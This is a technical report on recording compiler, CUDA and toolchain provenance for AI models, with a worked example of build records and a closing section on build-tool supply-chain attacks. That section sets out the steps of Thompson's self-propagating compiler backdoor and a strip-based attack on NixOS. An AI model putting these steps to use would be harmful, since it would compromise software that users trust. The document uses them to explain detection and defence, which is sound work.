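SPDX's build profile has a clearer place for compilers than SLSA does. SPDX's *Build* defines a build as using build tools to convert software inputs into software artifacts, and its usesTool relationship connects a build to each tool. The compiler can thus be a separate package with a name, a version and a digest. The hasHost relationship connects the build to the machine or image on which it ran.

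Anyone searching these records for a compiler still has to look under both usesTool and hasInput. SPDX allows the more general hasInput relationship for build tools when whoever writes the record doesn't know what kind of input something is. usesTool is optional, and buildType is the only build-specific field that SPDX's *Build* requires.

According to SPDX's *buildType*, the field gives a hint about the toolchain, platform or infrastructure, and one build can be nested inside another. A single compiler invocation can be its own build, which suits nvcc because it passes code to several other programs. The outer build could represent all of PyTorch, with inner builds for gcc and the GPU compiler, each with its own flags. Doing this for every file would produce thousands of entries, so an author would probably group files that share settings.

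SPDX can record build settings in two fields. `environment` holds variables set before the build starts, such as `USE_CUDA`, and `parameter` holds values passed to the builder, such as an optimisation level. SPDX takes the definitions of these fields from SLSA provenance but uses names that SLSA dropped in version 1.0. SLSA now divides settings by who controls them, because a verifier has to check the user's choices but not the platform's. SPDX's two fields don't make that distinction, so a program that converts an SPDX record to SLSA provenance has to find out from another source who controls each setting.

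SPDX's AI profile offers little for recording tools. Its *hyperparameter* field records training settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and *informationAboutTraining* is a free-text description of training methods and data. A developer could write "PyTorch 2.8, CUDA 12.8" in the free text, but a program would have trouble finding it there. Connecting the model to a PyTorch package with usesTool, which SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines for any two elements, would be better. *RelationshipType* also includes trainedOn, for connecting a model to its datasets.

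A developer can use the AI profile without the build profile. ISO's draft standard for SPDX 3 lists separate compliance points for the two. A buyer who asks only for "an SPDX 3 record of the model" may therefore get no build data.

SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January 2026 and warned that features might change before the final release. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the new version updates the AI and dataset profiles, records more provenance information and increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

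### Build tools in CycloneDX

CycloneDX, a format from the security foundation OWASP, has a section named "formulation" that describes how a product was made or deployed. It contains workflows made up of tasks, which are divided into steps. A step can hold the exact command that ran, including any compiler flags. SLSA's maintainers discourage this level of detail because they want a program to compare the provenance with expected values, whereas an investigator mainly wants to know what happened.

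The formulation section also has its own component list for the tools that the workflows used. Listing gcc there keeps it separate from the components of the finished product, so a program that scans only the main list won't wrongly report that the product contains a compiler. However, a scanner has to read the formulation section to find a flawed compiler.

CycloneDX has a component type for models, with a "model card" that describes architecture, datasets and performance. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* has sections on technical limitations, fairness assessments and environmental considerations. The additional property names that CycloneDX reserves for AI cover models, tokenizers (which split text into units for a model) and prompts. They include hyperparameters but not compilers, so a model's toolchain data also belongs in the formulation section.

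The table shows where each format can hold the main toolchain data for the chat service.

| Data | SLSA provenance | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler version | An entry in resolvedDependencies, with the version in its name, address or annotations | A package connected to the build by usesTool | A component in the formulation section |
| Compiler flags | externalParameters, or a file in the recorded source revision | The build's parameter field | The command in a workflow step |
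| Python interpreter | resolvedDependencies if the build used it | usesTool for the build, dependsOn for running the service | A formulation component for the build, an ordinary component for running the service |
| CUDA version | resolvedDependencies, or externalParameters if the user selected it | usesTool for the toolkit, hasStaticLink for a runtime library linked into the program | A formulation component for the toolkit, an ordinary component for the linked library |
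| Container digest | The digest of an entry in resolvedDependencies | The digest of an element connected by hasHost or hasInput | The digest of a container component in the formulation section |

For toolchain data alone, SPDX and CycloneDX are more convenient than SLSA provenance, because they have places meant for tools and versions. SLSA's advantage is its rules about who may write and sign the record. A developer can use both, because SLSA accepts other formats if they contain the equivalent information, and a build platform can sign an SPDX or CycloneDX document inside an in-toto attestation. A contract should name the exact field or relationship for each item, or the buyer's software will have to search every place the item could appear.

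### Signatures and provenance for AI models

A downloaded language model often consists of dozens of files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body that hosts SLSA, also has a specification for signing such models. The signing program calculates a digest for each file, lists the digests in an in-toto statement and signs the statement in a DSSE envelope, so one signature covers the entire model.

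With this signature, the chat company can confirm who signed the model and that the files haven't changed since. But the signature doesn't record how the developer made the files. If a supplier signs a TensorRT engine, the company knows whose engine it has, but not which version of TensorRT built it, from which weights or with which settings. A supplier could also unknowingly sign a model that somebody had already tampered with.

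SLSA provenance could supply the missing history. SLSA defines a build as a process that turns input artifacts into output artifacts, so training a model and converting it to an engine both count as builds. In October 2023, Google's open-source security team released prototypes for signing models and generating their provenance, and the work continued in the Sigstore project. The provenance prototype trained small image classifiers on GitHub Actions and produced provenance linking each model to its source repository and workflow.

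The project's signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025, when its provenance work was still a demonstration. SLSA 1.2 has tracks for builds and source code but none specifically for models. Developers can apply the build track to training, but they have to work out for themselves how to describe a training run.

Large models make this harder, because developers train them for weeks on their own GPU clusters instead of a public build service. A private cluster could still qualify for level 2 if the software that manages it generates and signs the provenance, since SLSA's hosting rule excludes only individual workstations. For level 3, that software would also have to keep the signing key away from the training code and isolate each run from earlier ones. Training runs often resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained weights. This seems compatible with isolation if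 the run explicitly requests the checkpoint, in which case the record should list it as a dependency.

The chat service can already apply SLSA's build track to its compiled model code. If the company generates vLLM's shared compilation cache on a hosted build platform with suitable GPUs, it can give the cache signed provenance that lists the PyTorch, vLLM and CUDA versions.

Even good provenance for a model would rarely include gcc. It would more likely list the container image in which training ran. To find which compiler built the code that does the arithmetic, a reader would have to identify the PyTorch package in that image and look for the compiler in the package's own provenance. For cuDNN, the reader could trace no further than the compiled binary from NVIDIA.

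## How the versions and settings are captured, with a worked example

SLSA, SPDX and CycloneDX have places for a value such as "gcc 13.2", but they mostly don't specify how a developer should obtain it. The developer can copy it from a configuration file, query the compiler, look in the finished binary or have the build platform log it. On a machine with two compilers, these methods can produce different values.

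Suppose engineers at the chat company have three jobs to record. They compile attention_kernels.so, a custom extension that speeds up part of the model on NVIDIA GPUs. They fine-tune the downloaded model, training it further on their own data. Then they compile the fine-tuned model for serving with vLLM. The methods they could use to record these jobs follow, from least to most trustworthy.

### Files that declare the tools

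The easiest method is to copy versions from files that the build reads. A container recipe, such as a Dockerfile, lists the commands that create an image. A lock file lists the Python packages to install, with exact versions and usually digests. Both files, like the toolchain definitions that NIST suggests, show only what the developers meant to use.

A recipe line that installs "gcc" without a version fetches whatever version the distribution offers that day. A lock file is stricter, but a typical one covers Python packages and leaves out gcc, nvcc and the GPU driver. It may also list digests for several PyTorch packages, one for each type of machine, without showing which one the installer chose. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, part of a guide to Google's build tool Bazel, says that a lock file does not necessarily list everything a script downloads during the build. VirtusLab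 advises developers to mark a record with such gaps as incomplete instead of filling them with declared values.

### Reports from tools and libraries

The engineers can run `gcc --version` and `nvcc --version` during the build and save the output. This records the versions of programs installed on the machine, but not always those of the programs the build uses, because nvcc can call a different gcc from the first one on the search path. Adding `--dryrun` to the build's nvcc command prints every command nvcc would run, including its call to the C++ compiler.

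A version number also leaves out the compiler's default options. OpenSSF's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025) recommends running `cc -v` on a source file, which prints the full command line, including options that the Linux distribution's maintainers chose.

Some libraries can report how they were built. In PyTorch, `torch.__config__.show()` describes the build of the installed copy. For official packages, the description includes the gcc version, the CUDA version and the target GPU architectures, so the chat company can recover some of the toolchain data missing from its SBOM. However, the function returns text meant for people, and PyTorch's source code for `torch.__config__` makes only the C++ flags available separately. TensorFlow's *tf.sysconfig.get_build_info* describes a similar function that returns a dictionary, which is easier for programs to read. The dictionary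 contains values set at compile time, such as the CUDA and cuDNN versions, but TensorFlow warns that the keys may differ between versions and platforms.

Readers can easily mistake a report on the current machine for a report on the build. PyTorch's *collect_env.py*, a script that users run when they report bugs, lists gcc, Clang and CMake versions next to the CUDA version used to compile PyTorch. The gcc version comes from the user's machine, which may not have been used to build PyTorch. MMEngine, a library for training models, reports the machine's gcc version and "PyTorch compiling details" as separate entries.

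The engineers could also build a version report into attention_kernels.so. Detectron2, a library for detecting objects in images, does this with its GPU extension. Its *collect env* script calls two functions in the extension, which return the compiler and CUDA versions. Such a report stays with the file when somebody copies it, but whoever compiles the extension can make the functions return anything.

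### Traces in the finished binary

Linux programs and libraries use the ELF file format, which divides each file into named sections. gcc writes its version into the `.comment` section. If a library contains parts from several compilers, the section may hold several versions. Red Hat's *annocheck examining the contents of binary files* (2019) describes a tool that searches a binary for these version strings and can print all of them.

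gcc can also record its options. Stanley (2010), in *-frecord-gcc-switches as default CFLAG?*, proposed that the Linux distribution Fedora turn on a feature that stores them in the compiled file. In Stanley's example, a small test program contained the entries `-mtune=generic`, `-g` and `-O2`, each on its own line. The method works less well for large libraries. As Jelinek (2011), in *-grecord-gcc-switches (PR other/32998)*, explained, the linker merges the entries from all source files into one set. If the engineers compile nine files with stack protection and forget it for the tenth, the merged list will still include stack protection.

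Jelinek proposed storing the compiler options for each source file as one string in the debugging data, which links machine code to lines of source code. GCC's *Options for Debugging Your Program* shows that the compiler now does this by default, with its version in the same string. But developers usually strip debugging data from a binary before release. The ordinary strip command leaves the compiler's version in `.comment`, so a released library often still contains the version but not the options.

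In the GCC mailing list thread *Introduce a new GCC option, --record-gcc-command-line* (2019), one objection to relying on debugging data was that it gets stripped out. Martin Liška replied that openSUSE, and probably Red Hat, build all their packages with debugging data and move it to separate packages, where anyone can read the options. The chat company could do the same by archiving a debug file for each release. OpenSSF explains how to split off this file and match it to the binary with a build ID, and advises storing it where attackers can't get it.

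Readers need the compiler's version to interpret even a complete list of options. *Re: RFA: Enhance information recorded by -frecord-gcc-switches* (Biener, 2017) is a reply to a message in which Nick Clifton of Red Hat pointed out that the recorded command line does not expand `-O2` into the optimisations it turns on. Readers who want to know whether the compiler used a particular optimisation may have to reconstruct the compilation.

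Red Hat's *The Annobin project* describes a more thorough method. A compiler plugin examines the command line and the compiler's internal state, then writes notes about them into the binary. According to Annobin's documentation, the build systems of Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux normally turn the plugin on automatically. It works with gcc and Clang, so in attention_kernels.so it could describe the CPU code but not the GPU code from NVIDIA's compiler.

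Go programs normally include the Go version, the versions of their libraries and many build settings, which `go version -m` prints. The Rust compiler writes its version into the program, but developers need an extra tool, such as cargo-auditable, to embed a list of libraries.

### Debian's .buildinfo files

Debian, a Linux distribution, has a file format called .buildinfo for recording the environment of a build. dpkg's *deb-buildinfo* specifies that the file gives the SHA-256 digest of each output and the exact version of every installed package that might have affected the build. The list covers the packages that the source code declares as build requirements, Debian's standard build tools and everything these depend on, so it includes gcc even if the developer didn't declare it.

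The file can also record environment variables known to affect builds, and it has a field for signs that the machine was not clean. One such sign is a program in /usr/local/bin, where people often install software by hand. Because the kernel version might be sensitive, dpkg leaves it out unless the builder asks for it.

For AI software, the main weakness is that the list includes only Debian packages. NVIDIA's own installer puts CUDA in a directory such as /usr/local/cuda-12.8, which dpkg's warnings do not cover. If the engineers installed CUDA this way, a .buildinfo file for their extension could list the exact gcc package but omit nvcc. The list also identifies packages by version, not digest, and shows what was installed rather than what ran.

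### Observation by the build platform

The best evidence comes from a platform that monitors the build from outside. It can record the digest of the image it starts and of each file it downloads, before the developer's script can change anything. It can also trace the build to find out which of two installed compilers ran. On Linux, for example, the strace utility can log every program that a build starts and every file it opens. Tracing slows the build. It also produces very long logs, so a company might keep only the list of programs and their digests.

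VirtusLab separates the fields that the platform measures from those that the build reports. If the engineers' script writes "gcc 13.2" into a file, the value is only reported, even if the platform copies it into signed provenance. SLSA recommends that the page at the builder.id URI list the reported fields.

Caches can make even a careful platform's records inaccurate. Large projects often save compiled files and reuse them when the source has not changed, so some of the code in a library may come from an earlier build on another machine. VirtusLab notes that checking a cached file's digest confirms its contents but not who produced it. For release builds, the engineers can turn the cache off or accept entries only from the same trusted platform.

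### Hardening options and how to check them

Hardening options, which make programs harder to attack, are the clearest example of the compiler "features" in NIST's suggestion. OpenSSF's guide covers these options for gcc and Clang. The table lists four that matter for C++ code such as the CPU part of attention_kernels.so.

| Option | Effect | Sign in the finished binary |
|---|---|---|
| `-fstack-protector-strong` | Stops the program if an overlong input overwrites a guard value in memory | A reference to `__stack_chk_fail` |
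| `-fPIC` for libraries, `-fPIE -pie` for programs | Lets the code run at any memory address | File type DYN instead of EXEC |
| `-D_FORTIFY_SOURCE=3` | Replaces some risky C functions with versions that check lengths | References to functions such as `__memcpy_chk` |
| `-Wl,-z,relro -Wl,-z,now` | Makes a table of function addresses read-only after loading | Markings called RELRO and BIND_NOW |

Stack protection places a guard value, called a canary, in the memory where a function keeps its local data and return address. Before the function returns, added code checks the canary. An attacker who writes past the end of a buffer to change the return address will normally overwrite the canary too, and the program stops before it can jump to the attacker's address. The "strong" variant uses a broader rule than the basic one to choose which functions to protect.

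Position-independent code lets Linux load a program or library at a random address each time. Many attacks reuse code that is already in memory, so they become harder when the attacker can't predict where that code is. Red Hat's *Options for hardening code with the GCC* describes `-fPIC` as mandatory for dynamically linked libraries, such as attention_kernels.so. For a main program, it recommends `-fPIE` and `-pie`.

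The compiler's version does not show whether these protections were on. The gcc project leaves them off by default, many distributions turn some of them on, and whoever builds gcc can choose the defaults for stack protection and position independence. Two copies of gcc 13.2 can therefore give the same source code different protection, even with the same command. A developer's own options can also change the result, and when two conflict, gcc usually uses the later one. gcc 14 added `-fhardened`, which turns on a set of protections, but the set may change between major releases. If the developer also specifies the weaker `-fstack-protector`, gcc uses that instead of the strong variant that `-fhardened` would otherwise turn on.

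A list of flags alone is not enough either. On 64-bit Arm processors, some versions of gcc accept the stack-protection option but may fail to detect overflows of local variables whose size is set at run time. An investigator needs the gcc version, the option and the target processor to identify software with this weakness.

Linux's readelf program can show the signs in the table. For example, a script in Fedora's package repository searches the output of `readelf -s` for `__stack_chk_fail` and reports "Canary found" if it finds it. One protected function is enough to produce that result, so it does not show that the compiler protected every file. The check can also fail on a correctly built program. Ubuntu's *hardening-check* warns of false alarms when a program keeps no character arrays on the stack, because the compiler then has nothing to protect. Annobin's notes or a build log can settle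 such cases by showing which option the compiler received.

Some settings leave no trace in the binary, so only a record from the build can confirm them. Aldur's *OpenSSF Compiler Hardening Guide Compliance Analysis*, part of a binary scanner's documentation, reports that the scanner covers all 17 of the guide's run-time protections but, for this reason, none of its 10 recommendations on compiler warnings. NIST's example of treating warnings as errors is one of these settings.

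Hardening options usually protect only the code compiled with them. If the engineers turn on stack protection for their extension, the prebuilt PyTorch package that loads it does not change.

### Compiling the GPU extension

The engineers run the first build in a container on their hosted build platform. All values in this table and the rest of the example are illustrative.

| Value | Illustrative record | How to obtain it |
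|---|---|---|
| Source code | Revision 9f2c… | The platform's record of the revision it fetched |
| Build image | Digest 7a10… | The platform's record of the image it started |
| C++ compiler | gcc 13.2.0, Ubuntu package 13.2.0-23ubuntu4 | `g++ --version`, checked against the package list |
| Compiler's digest | 61be… | `sha256sum` on the file that `g++ -print-prog-name=cc1plus` locates |
| CUDA compiler | nvcc 12.8.93 and its digest | `nvcc --version` and `sha256sum` |
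| PyTorch | 2.8.0 for CUDA 12.8, with the package's digest | `torch.__version__` and the installer's log |
| Flags | `-O2 -fstack-protector-strong -fPIC` for C++, others for the GPU code | A full build log and nvcc's `--dryrun` output |
| Target GPU | Architecture 9.0 (H100) | The build settings, checked with NVIDIA's `cuobjdump --list-elf` |
| Output | attention_kernels.so, digest ba7816bf… | `sha256sum` after the build |

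The `g++` command is only a small program that starts others. A separate program called cc1plus translates the C++, and an assembler and a linker do the rest. A digest of `g++` alone would not change if somebody replaced cc1plus. The image's digest covers all of these programs.

The engineers should take the flags from the log instead of copying the list in OpenSSF's guide. That list includes `-Wl,-z,nodlopen`, which prevents programs from loading a library on request with the `dlopen` function. Python uses `dlopen` to load extensions, so `attention_kernels.so` must be built without this option. The build needs no GPU driver or random seed, so the engineers can record both as "not applicable".

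### Fine-tuning the model

For the second record, most of the important inputs are files and settings rather than compilers.

| Value | Illustrative record | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model and training data | A digest for each file | `sha256sum` before training starts |
| Training image | Digest c4d9… | The cluster manager's record |
| Training code | Revision 9f2c… | The cluster manager's record |
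| PyTorch and its compiler | PyTorch 2.8.0, the gcc version and flags of its build | `torch.__version__` and `torch.__config__.show()` |
| GPU extension | Digest ba7816bf… | `sha256sum` on the copy that the program loads |
| Training settings | Learning rate, batch size, number format, whether torch.compile was on | The final configuration after all overrides |
| Random seed | 1234 | The final configuration and the training log |
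| GPUs and driver | Eight H100s, driver 570.124.06 | `nvidia-smi` on each server |
| Output | chat-model.safetensors, digest 2b7e1516… | `sha256sum` after training |

A random seed is the starting number for a program that generates random-looking values. Training uses these values for tasks such as shuffling examples. Python, NumPy and PyTorch each have their own generator, and a run on eight GPUs may give each process a different seed. The engineers should therefore record how the training program derives every seed from 1234. If training resumes from a checkpoint, they also need the checkpoint's digest and the saved state of the generators.

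If the engineers use torch.compile during training, this step also includes model compilation, so they should add the compiler settings and the Triton version.

Existing tools don't automate all of this. *SLSA for Models*, the documentation for the provenance prototype that Google's security team started, lists training on GPUs as future work.

### Compiling the model for serving

For the third record, the engineers start vLLM on a build machine with the same type of GPU as the production servers. vLLM compiles the model and fills its cache, which the engineers pack into an archive and distribute.

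| Value | Illustrative record | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving image | Digest 9d41c0de… | The platform's record of the image it started |
| Software versions | vLLM 0.11.0, PyTorch 2.8.0, Triton 3.4.0 | The installed package list |
| GPU assembler | Version and digest of ptxas | `ptxas --version` and `sha256sum` on the copy that Triton uses |
| Compiler settings | serve.yaml at revision 9f2c…, relevant environment variables | The source revision and vLLM's start-up log |
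| GPU and driver | H100, architecture 9.0, driver 570.124.06 | `torch.cuda.get_device_capability()` and `nvidia-smi` |
| Inputs | The digests of the extension and the fine-tuned model | `sha256sum` before vLLM starts |
| Output | compile-cache.tar, digest 3c6ef372… | `sha256sum` after compilation |

The entry for ptxas, NVIDIA's GPU assembler, is easy to get wrong. Triton comes with its own copy, which may differ from the one in the CUDA toolkit on the same machine. A record that lists only CUDA 12.8 may therefore identify the wrong assembler for the model's kernels.

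Two runs can produce different code, even though no random seed is involved, if TorchInductor times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, because small timing differences can change which version it keeps. The tuning settings show how TorchInductor chose, but only the archive preserves the result.

### Linking the records by digest

The following JSON is a complete SLSA provenance predicate for the cache. The enclosing in-toto statement would name compile-cache.tar and its digest as the subject. The digests, the versions and any identifier that begins with "urn:example" are placeholders.

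```json
{
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "urn:example:vllm-compile-cache:v1",
    "externalParameters": {
      "configuration": "serve.yaml"
    },
    "internalParameters": {
      "gpu": "NVIDIA H100",
      "driver": "570.124.06"
    },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      {
        "name": "source",
        "digest": {
          "gitCommit": "9f2c9f2c9f2c9f2c9f2c9f2c9f2c9f2c9f2c9f2c"
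        }
      },
      {
        "name": "attention_kernels.so",
        "digest": {
          "sha256": "ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad"
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "chat-model.safetensors",
        "digest": {
          "sha256": "2b7e15162b7e15162b7e15162b7e15162b7e15162b7e15162b7e15162b7e1516"
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "serving-image",
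        "digest": {
          "sha256": "9d41c0de9d41c0de9d41c0de9d41c0de9d41c0de9d41c0de9d41c0de9d41c0de"
        },
        "annotations": {
          "vllm": "0.11.0",
          "torch": "2.8.0",
          "triton": "3.4.0"
        }
      }
    ]
  },
  "runDetails": {
    "builder": {
      "id": "urn:example:build-service-b"
    },
    "metadata": {
      "invocationId": "run-4182"
    }
  }
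}
```

The digest of attention_kernels.so is the subject of the first record and an input in the other two. The digest of chat-model.safetensors is the subject of the second record and an input in the third. An investigator who starts with the cache can therefore find the fine-tuning record, then the extension's record and the gcc package it lists. They can use the invocation ID to find the platform's logs for this run.

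The vLLM cache contains compiled code rather than weights. The record still lists the weights because vLLM loads them at startup and they identify the model the engineers used. The other tools in the third table could have their own entries or stay in an SBOM for the serving image.

The links work only if the digests in every record are calculated the same way. This is simple for a single file but not for a model stored as a directory. *SLSA for Models* reports that its provenance and model-signing tools produce different hashes for directories. The engineers can avoid the problem by listing each file separately.

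They should also test whether their checks detect a bad record. VirtusLab suggests attaching valid provenance to a different file, changing a parameter and removing a required input. Its example program rejects a record that is marked complete but lacks a required tool, and returns "unknown" if the record is marked incomplete.

### Common recording errors

A common mistake is to record a container image by a tag such as "latest". A tag is a label that the image's publisher can move to a new image at any time. If the engineers record "pytorch:latest" in March and look it up in June, they may find an image with a different compiler. Tags that look precise, such as "ubuntu:24.04", can move too. The engineers should record the digest of the image that the platform started, and can keep the tag for readers' convenience.

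A version without a digest causes similar confusion. "PyTorch 2.8.0" describes several official packages for different CUDA versions and processors, as well as any copy compiled from the same source. The digest of the installed package distinguishes them. The version is still necessary, because vulnerability reports usually list affected versions and nobody can work out a version from an unfamiliar digest.

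Linux distributions often patch a compiler but keep the original version number. Ubuntu's gcc 13.2.0 can therefore differ from the gcc project's release, and two revisions of Ubuntu's package can differ from each other. The "-23ubuntu4" in the extension's record identifies the revision. If the engineers shortened the entry to "gcc 13.2", they could wrongly conclude that the compiler has a bug that Ubuntu has fixed, or miss a bug that Ubuntu introduced.

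Environment variables can change the generated code without appearing in the build command. `CUDA_HOME` can determine which CUDA toolkit compiles a PyTorch extension, and `NVCC_APPEND_FLAGS` adds options to every nvcc command. `TORCH_CUDA_ARCH_LIST` sets the target GPUs. If it is unset, PyTorch's extension builder normally targets the GPUs it finds on the build machine, so the same command can produce different files on two machines. The record should give the value of each such variable or note that it is unset. Saving the entire environment would be risky because it often contains passwords and access keys.

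### Recording compilation on the serving machine

If the engineers don't distribute a cache, each production server compiles the model itself. vLLM finishes compiling before it accepts requests, so a start-up script can write the record at that point. The record should include the values in the serving table, the server's identity, the time and a digest for every file in the new cache.

On later starts, vLLM may reuse the cache without compiling anything. The script should then check the files' digests and refer to the original record. If it wrote a new record with the current tool versions, it could attribute the cached code to a compiler that the company installed later.

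A record from a production server is weaker evidence than one from a separate build platform, because an attacker who controls the server can alter both the compiled code and the record. Immediately sending the record to another system makes later changes easier to detect. With a distributed cache, the company can also make the files read-only and raise an alarm whenever a server tries to compile something new.

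The GPU driver needs its own entry because it is installed on the host, outside the container. A driver update can change the PTX compiler without changing the serving image or its digest. The script should therefore record the driver version and GPU model at every start.

The engineers can avoid some of this compilation by including machine code for the server's exact GPU in attention_kernels.so. To check whether the library has suitable machine code, they can set `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT` to 1, which stops the driver from compiling its embedded PTX. If the code is missing, the kernels will fail to load, and the engineers will know that the driver would otherwise have compiled them.

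## What a record of the compiler can prove in principle

A fully accurate build record can still name a compiler that inserts malicious code into the programs it compiles. Once somebody discovers the malicious code, the record helps investigators find the affected programs. The record does little to help anyone discover the code, because it need not appear in any source file.

### Thompson's malicious compiler

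Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how this can happen in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with a puzzle from his student days, which was to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra text, which it also copies.

Thompson then turned to the C compiler, which is itself a C program, so each version of the compiler translates the source code of the next. Programmers write special characters as short codes, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose they want the compiler to accept a new code, `\v`, for a vertical tab. The existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so they first write the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source, then compile it and install the result. They can then replace 11 with `\v`, and the new compiler will translate it correctly. The number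 11 no longer appears in the source, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

Thompson combined the two ideas into an attack:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and miscompiles it, so that it also accepts a password the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces into the new compiler.
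3. The attacker compiles this source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.

From then on, the source of both the compiler and the login program is clean, so reviewing it doesn't reveal the attack. Recompiling the compiler doesn't help either, because the installed copy inserts both pieces again. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson successfully used the attack against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

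Suppose somebody has planted such code in the copy of gcc 13.2 that the chat company uses to compile attention_kernels.so. The company's record gives the right version, digest, flags and source revision. The Linux distribution that supplied gcc may have its own record, which truthfully shows that it compiled the official source with gcc 13.1. Nobody could find the attack by checking these records, since every entry is true.

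The records become useful when somebody finds the malicious code by other means. The digest then distinguishes the bad copy of gcc 13.2 from the many good ones. But the attack also spreads to later compilers, so if the bad copy built gcc 14, a search for the bad copy's digest would miss everything the company compiled with gcc 14. To find those products, investigators also need to know which compiler built each compiler.

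### Attacks through other build tools

Thompson noted that he could have picked an assembler, a loader or even a processor's microcode instead of a compiler. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the attack with GNU strip, a utility that removes debugging data and other information from finished programs. They tampered with the copy of strip in the small set of ready-made programs from which the Linux distribution NixOS builds everything else. When NixOS rebuilt strip from clean source, the old copy processed the new one and added the malicious code to it. The new copy then added malicious code to other programs in the same way.

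The researchers built a complete graphical installer this way. Of the 3,791 programs in it that they could run from the command line, 3,790 carried the added code. The exception was Firefox, which NixOS builds without using strip. No build or functional test failed.

The chat company's record of its GPU extension lists the C++ and CUDA compilers but not strip, which only the image's digest covers. Malka and colleagues found that a second utility, patchelf, could carry the attack in the same way, and that the ordinary commands for copying files into place might too. A developer who lists tools by hand could easily leave these out, which is another reason to record the image's digest and keep the image.

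### Four claims about a build tool

Developers can back up a statement about their compiler with evidence of very different strength. The table goes from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What it establishes | What an attacker must control to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A self-reported version | The build reported "gcc 13.2" | The build script, or the program that runs under the name gcc |
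| A signed digest of the tool | The build platform measured these exact bytes | The platform or its signing key, or the tool before it reaches the platform |
| Provenance for the tool, for the tools that built it, and so on | Each tool came from a known source through a known platform | Any one platform in the chain, or the tool at which the chain starts |
| Independent rebuilding | Several parties got the same output from the same source | Every rebuilder, or something they all use, such as the compiler |

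An attacker who replaces gcc on the company's build machine can make the replacement print "gcc 13.2", so the version alone offers no protection. But the replacement's digest will differ from the one the Linux distribution published. If the attacker breaks into the distribution's download server and replaces both the package and the published digest, the digests will match. Provenance for gcc would still expose the change, because the attacker can't sign as the distribution's build platform. An attacker who controls that platform can produce valid provenance, and only a rebuild somewhere else would reveal the difference. If the malicious code is in a compiler that the rebuilders also use, the version, digest, provenance and rebuild checks will all pass.

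SLSA 1.2 relies mainly on recursive provenance to deal with compromised build tools. In its example, a build uses tar to pack a program into an archive, and an attacker has compromised the operating system's tar package so that tar adds a backdoor to the program. SLSA's solution is to have the build platform check its tools, or the disk image that contains them, against their own provenance before each build. This detects a copy of tar altered after its legitimate build. If the attacker instead compromised the tools that built tar, tar's provenance may still be valid. SLSA describes the solution as partial, and its guiding principles recommend keeping the number of trusted platforms small.

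### Reproducible builds

People can inspect source code, but most install ready-made binaries. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes how attackers can exploit this, for example by compromising the servers on which a Linux distribution compiles its packages or by coercing an engineer. If a build is reproducible, independent people can compile the same source and compare their result with the published file. An attacker who tampers with one build machine can't make the others produce the same altered file.

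Lilly (2026), an engineer at Meta, states in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* that rebuilders need the same toolchain as the original developer. If a rebuilder doesn't know which release of gcc the developer used, a harmless difference between two releases can look like an attack. The best theoretical argument for recording toolchain data is that it lets other people check a binary without relying on the developer's word.

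Anyone trying to reproduce a build needs more than the compiler's version. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists timestamps, directory names, the order in which a file system returns files, and uninitialised memory among the things that can change the output. Wheeler tried to recreate the gcc package in Fedora Linux and had trouble even with help from Red Hat, because distributors do not always record enough detail. Comparing his build with the original could quickly reveal a missing directory name, but the cause of other differences was less obvious.

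Rebuilding also requires access to the full toolchain, a deterministic environment and about as much computing power as the original build, according to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026). Outsiders cannot access the full toolchain for NVIDIA's cuDNN and don't have its source code.

Even a perfect match doesn't rule out Thompson's attack. If the original developer and every rebuilder use the same malicious compiler, they will all get the same malicious program. Malka and colleagues make the same point about strip. Anyone who rebuilds NixOS from the tampered starting programs will reproduce the added code bit for bit.

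### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler answers Thompson by testing one compiler with another. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions and tried it on real compilers.

The test involves three compilers. A is the binary under test. P, its "parent", is the compiler that supposedly produced A, and is often just an earlier version. T is a different compiler that the tester trusts. The tester also needs the source code of A and P. If `compile(source, compiler)` stands for the result of compiling some source with a given compiler, the procedure is:

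```
check:   compile(source of A, P)        should equal A
stage1 = compile(source of P, T)
stage2 = compile(source of A, stage1)
compare stage2 with A, bit for bit
```

The first line repeats the build that supposedly produced A. Wheeler strongly recommends it because it shows whether the tester has the right source, settings and tools. A malicious compiler can pass this check, so the other steps are still necessary.

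T will almost certainly generate different machine code than the compiler that originally built P did, so `stage1` and P will contain different bytes. But they come from the same source, so they should behave the same way, just as a program that calculates 2+2 prints 4 whichever compiler translated it. A compiler's job is to turn source into machine code, so `stage1` and P should produce identical files from the source of A. If P had carried Thompson's code and passed it to A, `stage1` would lack that code, and `stage2` would differ from A.

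Developers often compile a new compiler with itself before they release it. When they do, A and P have the same source, so the tester compiles that source with T and then compiles it again with the resulting compiler.

The method rests on several assumptions:

- T, the machines and the program that compares the files contain nothing malicious that affects this test. T may be slow or have bugs that don't matter here.
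- T interprets the source of P as its developers intended, including any non-standard features of the language.
- The compiler described by the source of P is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same input.
- The tester has the correct source code and controls every other input that affects the output.

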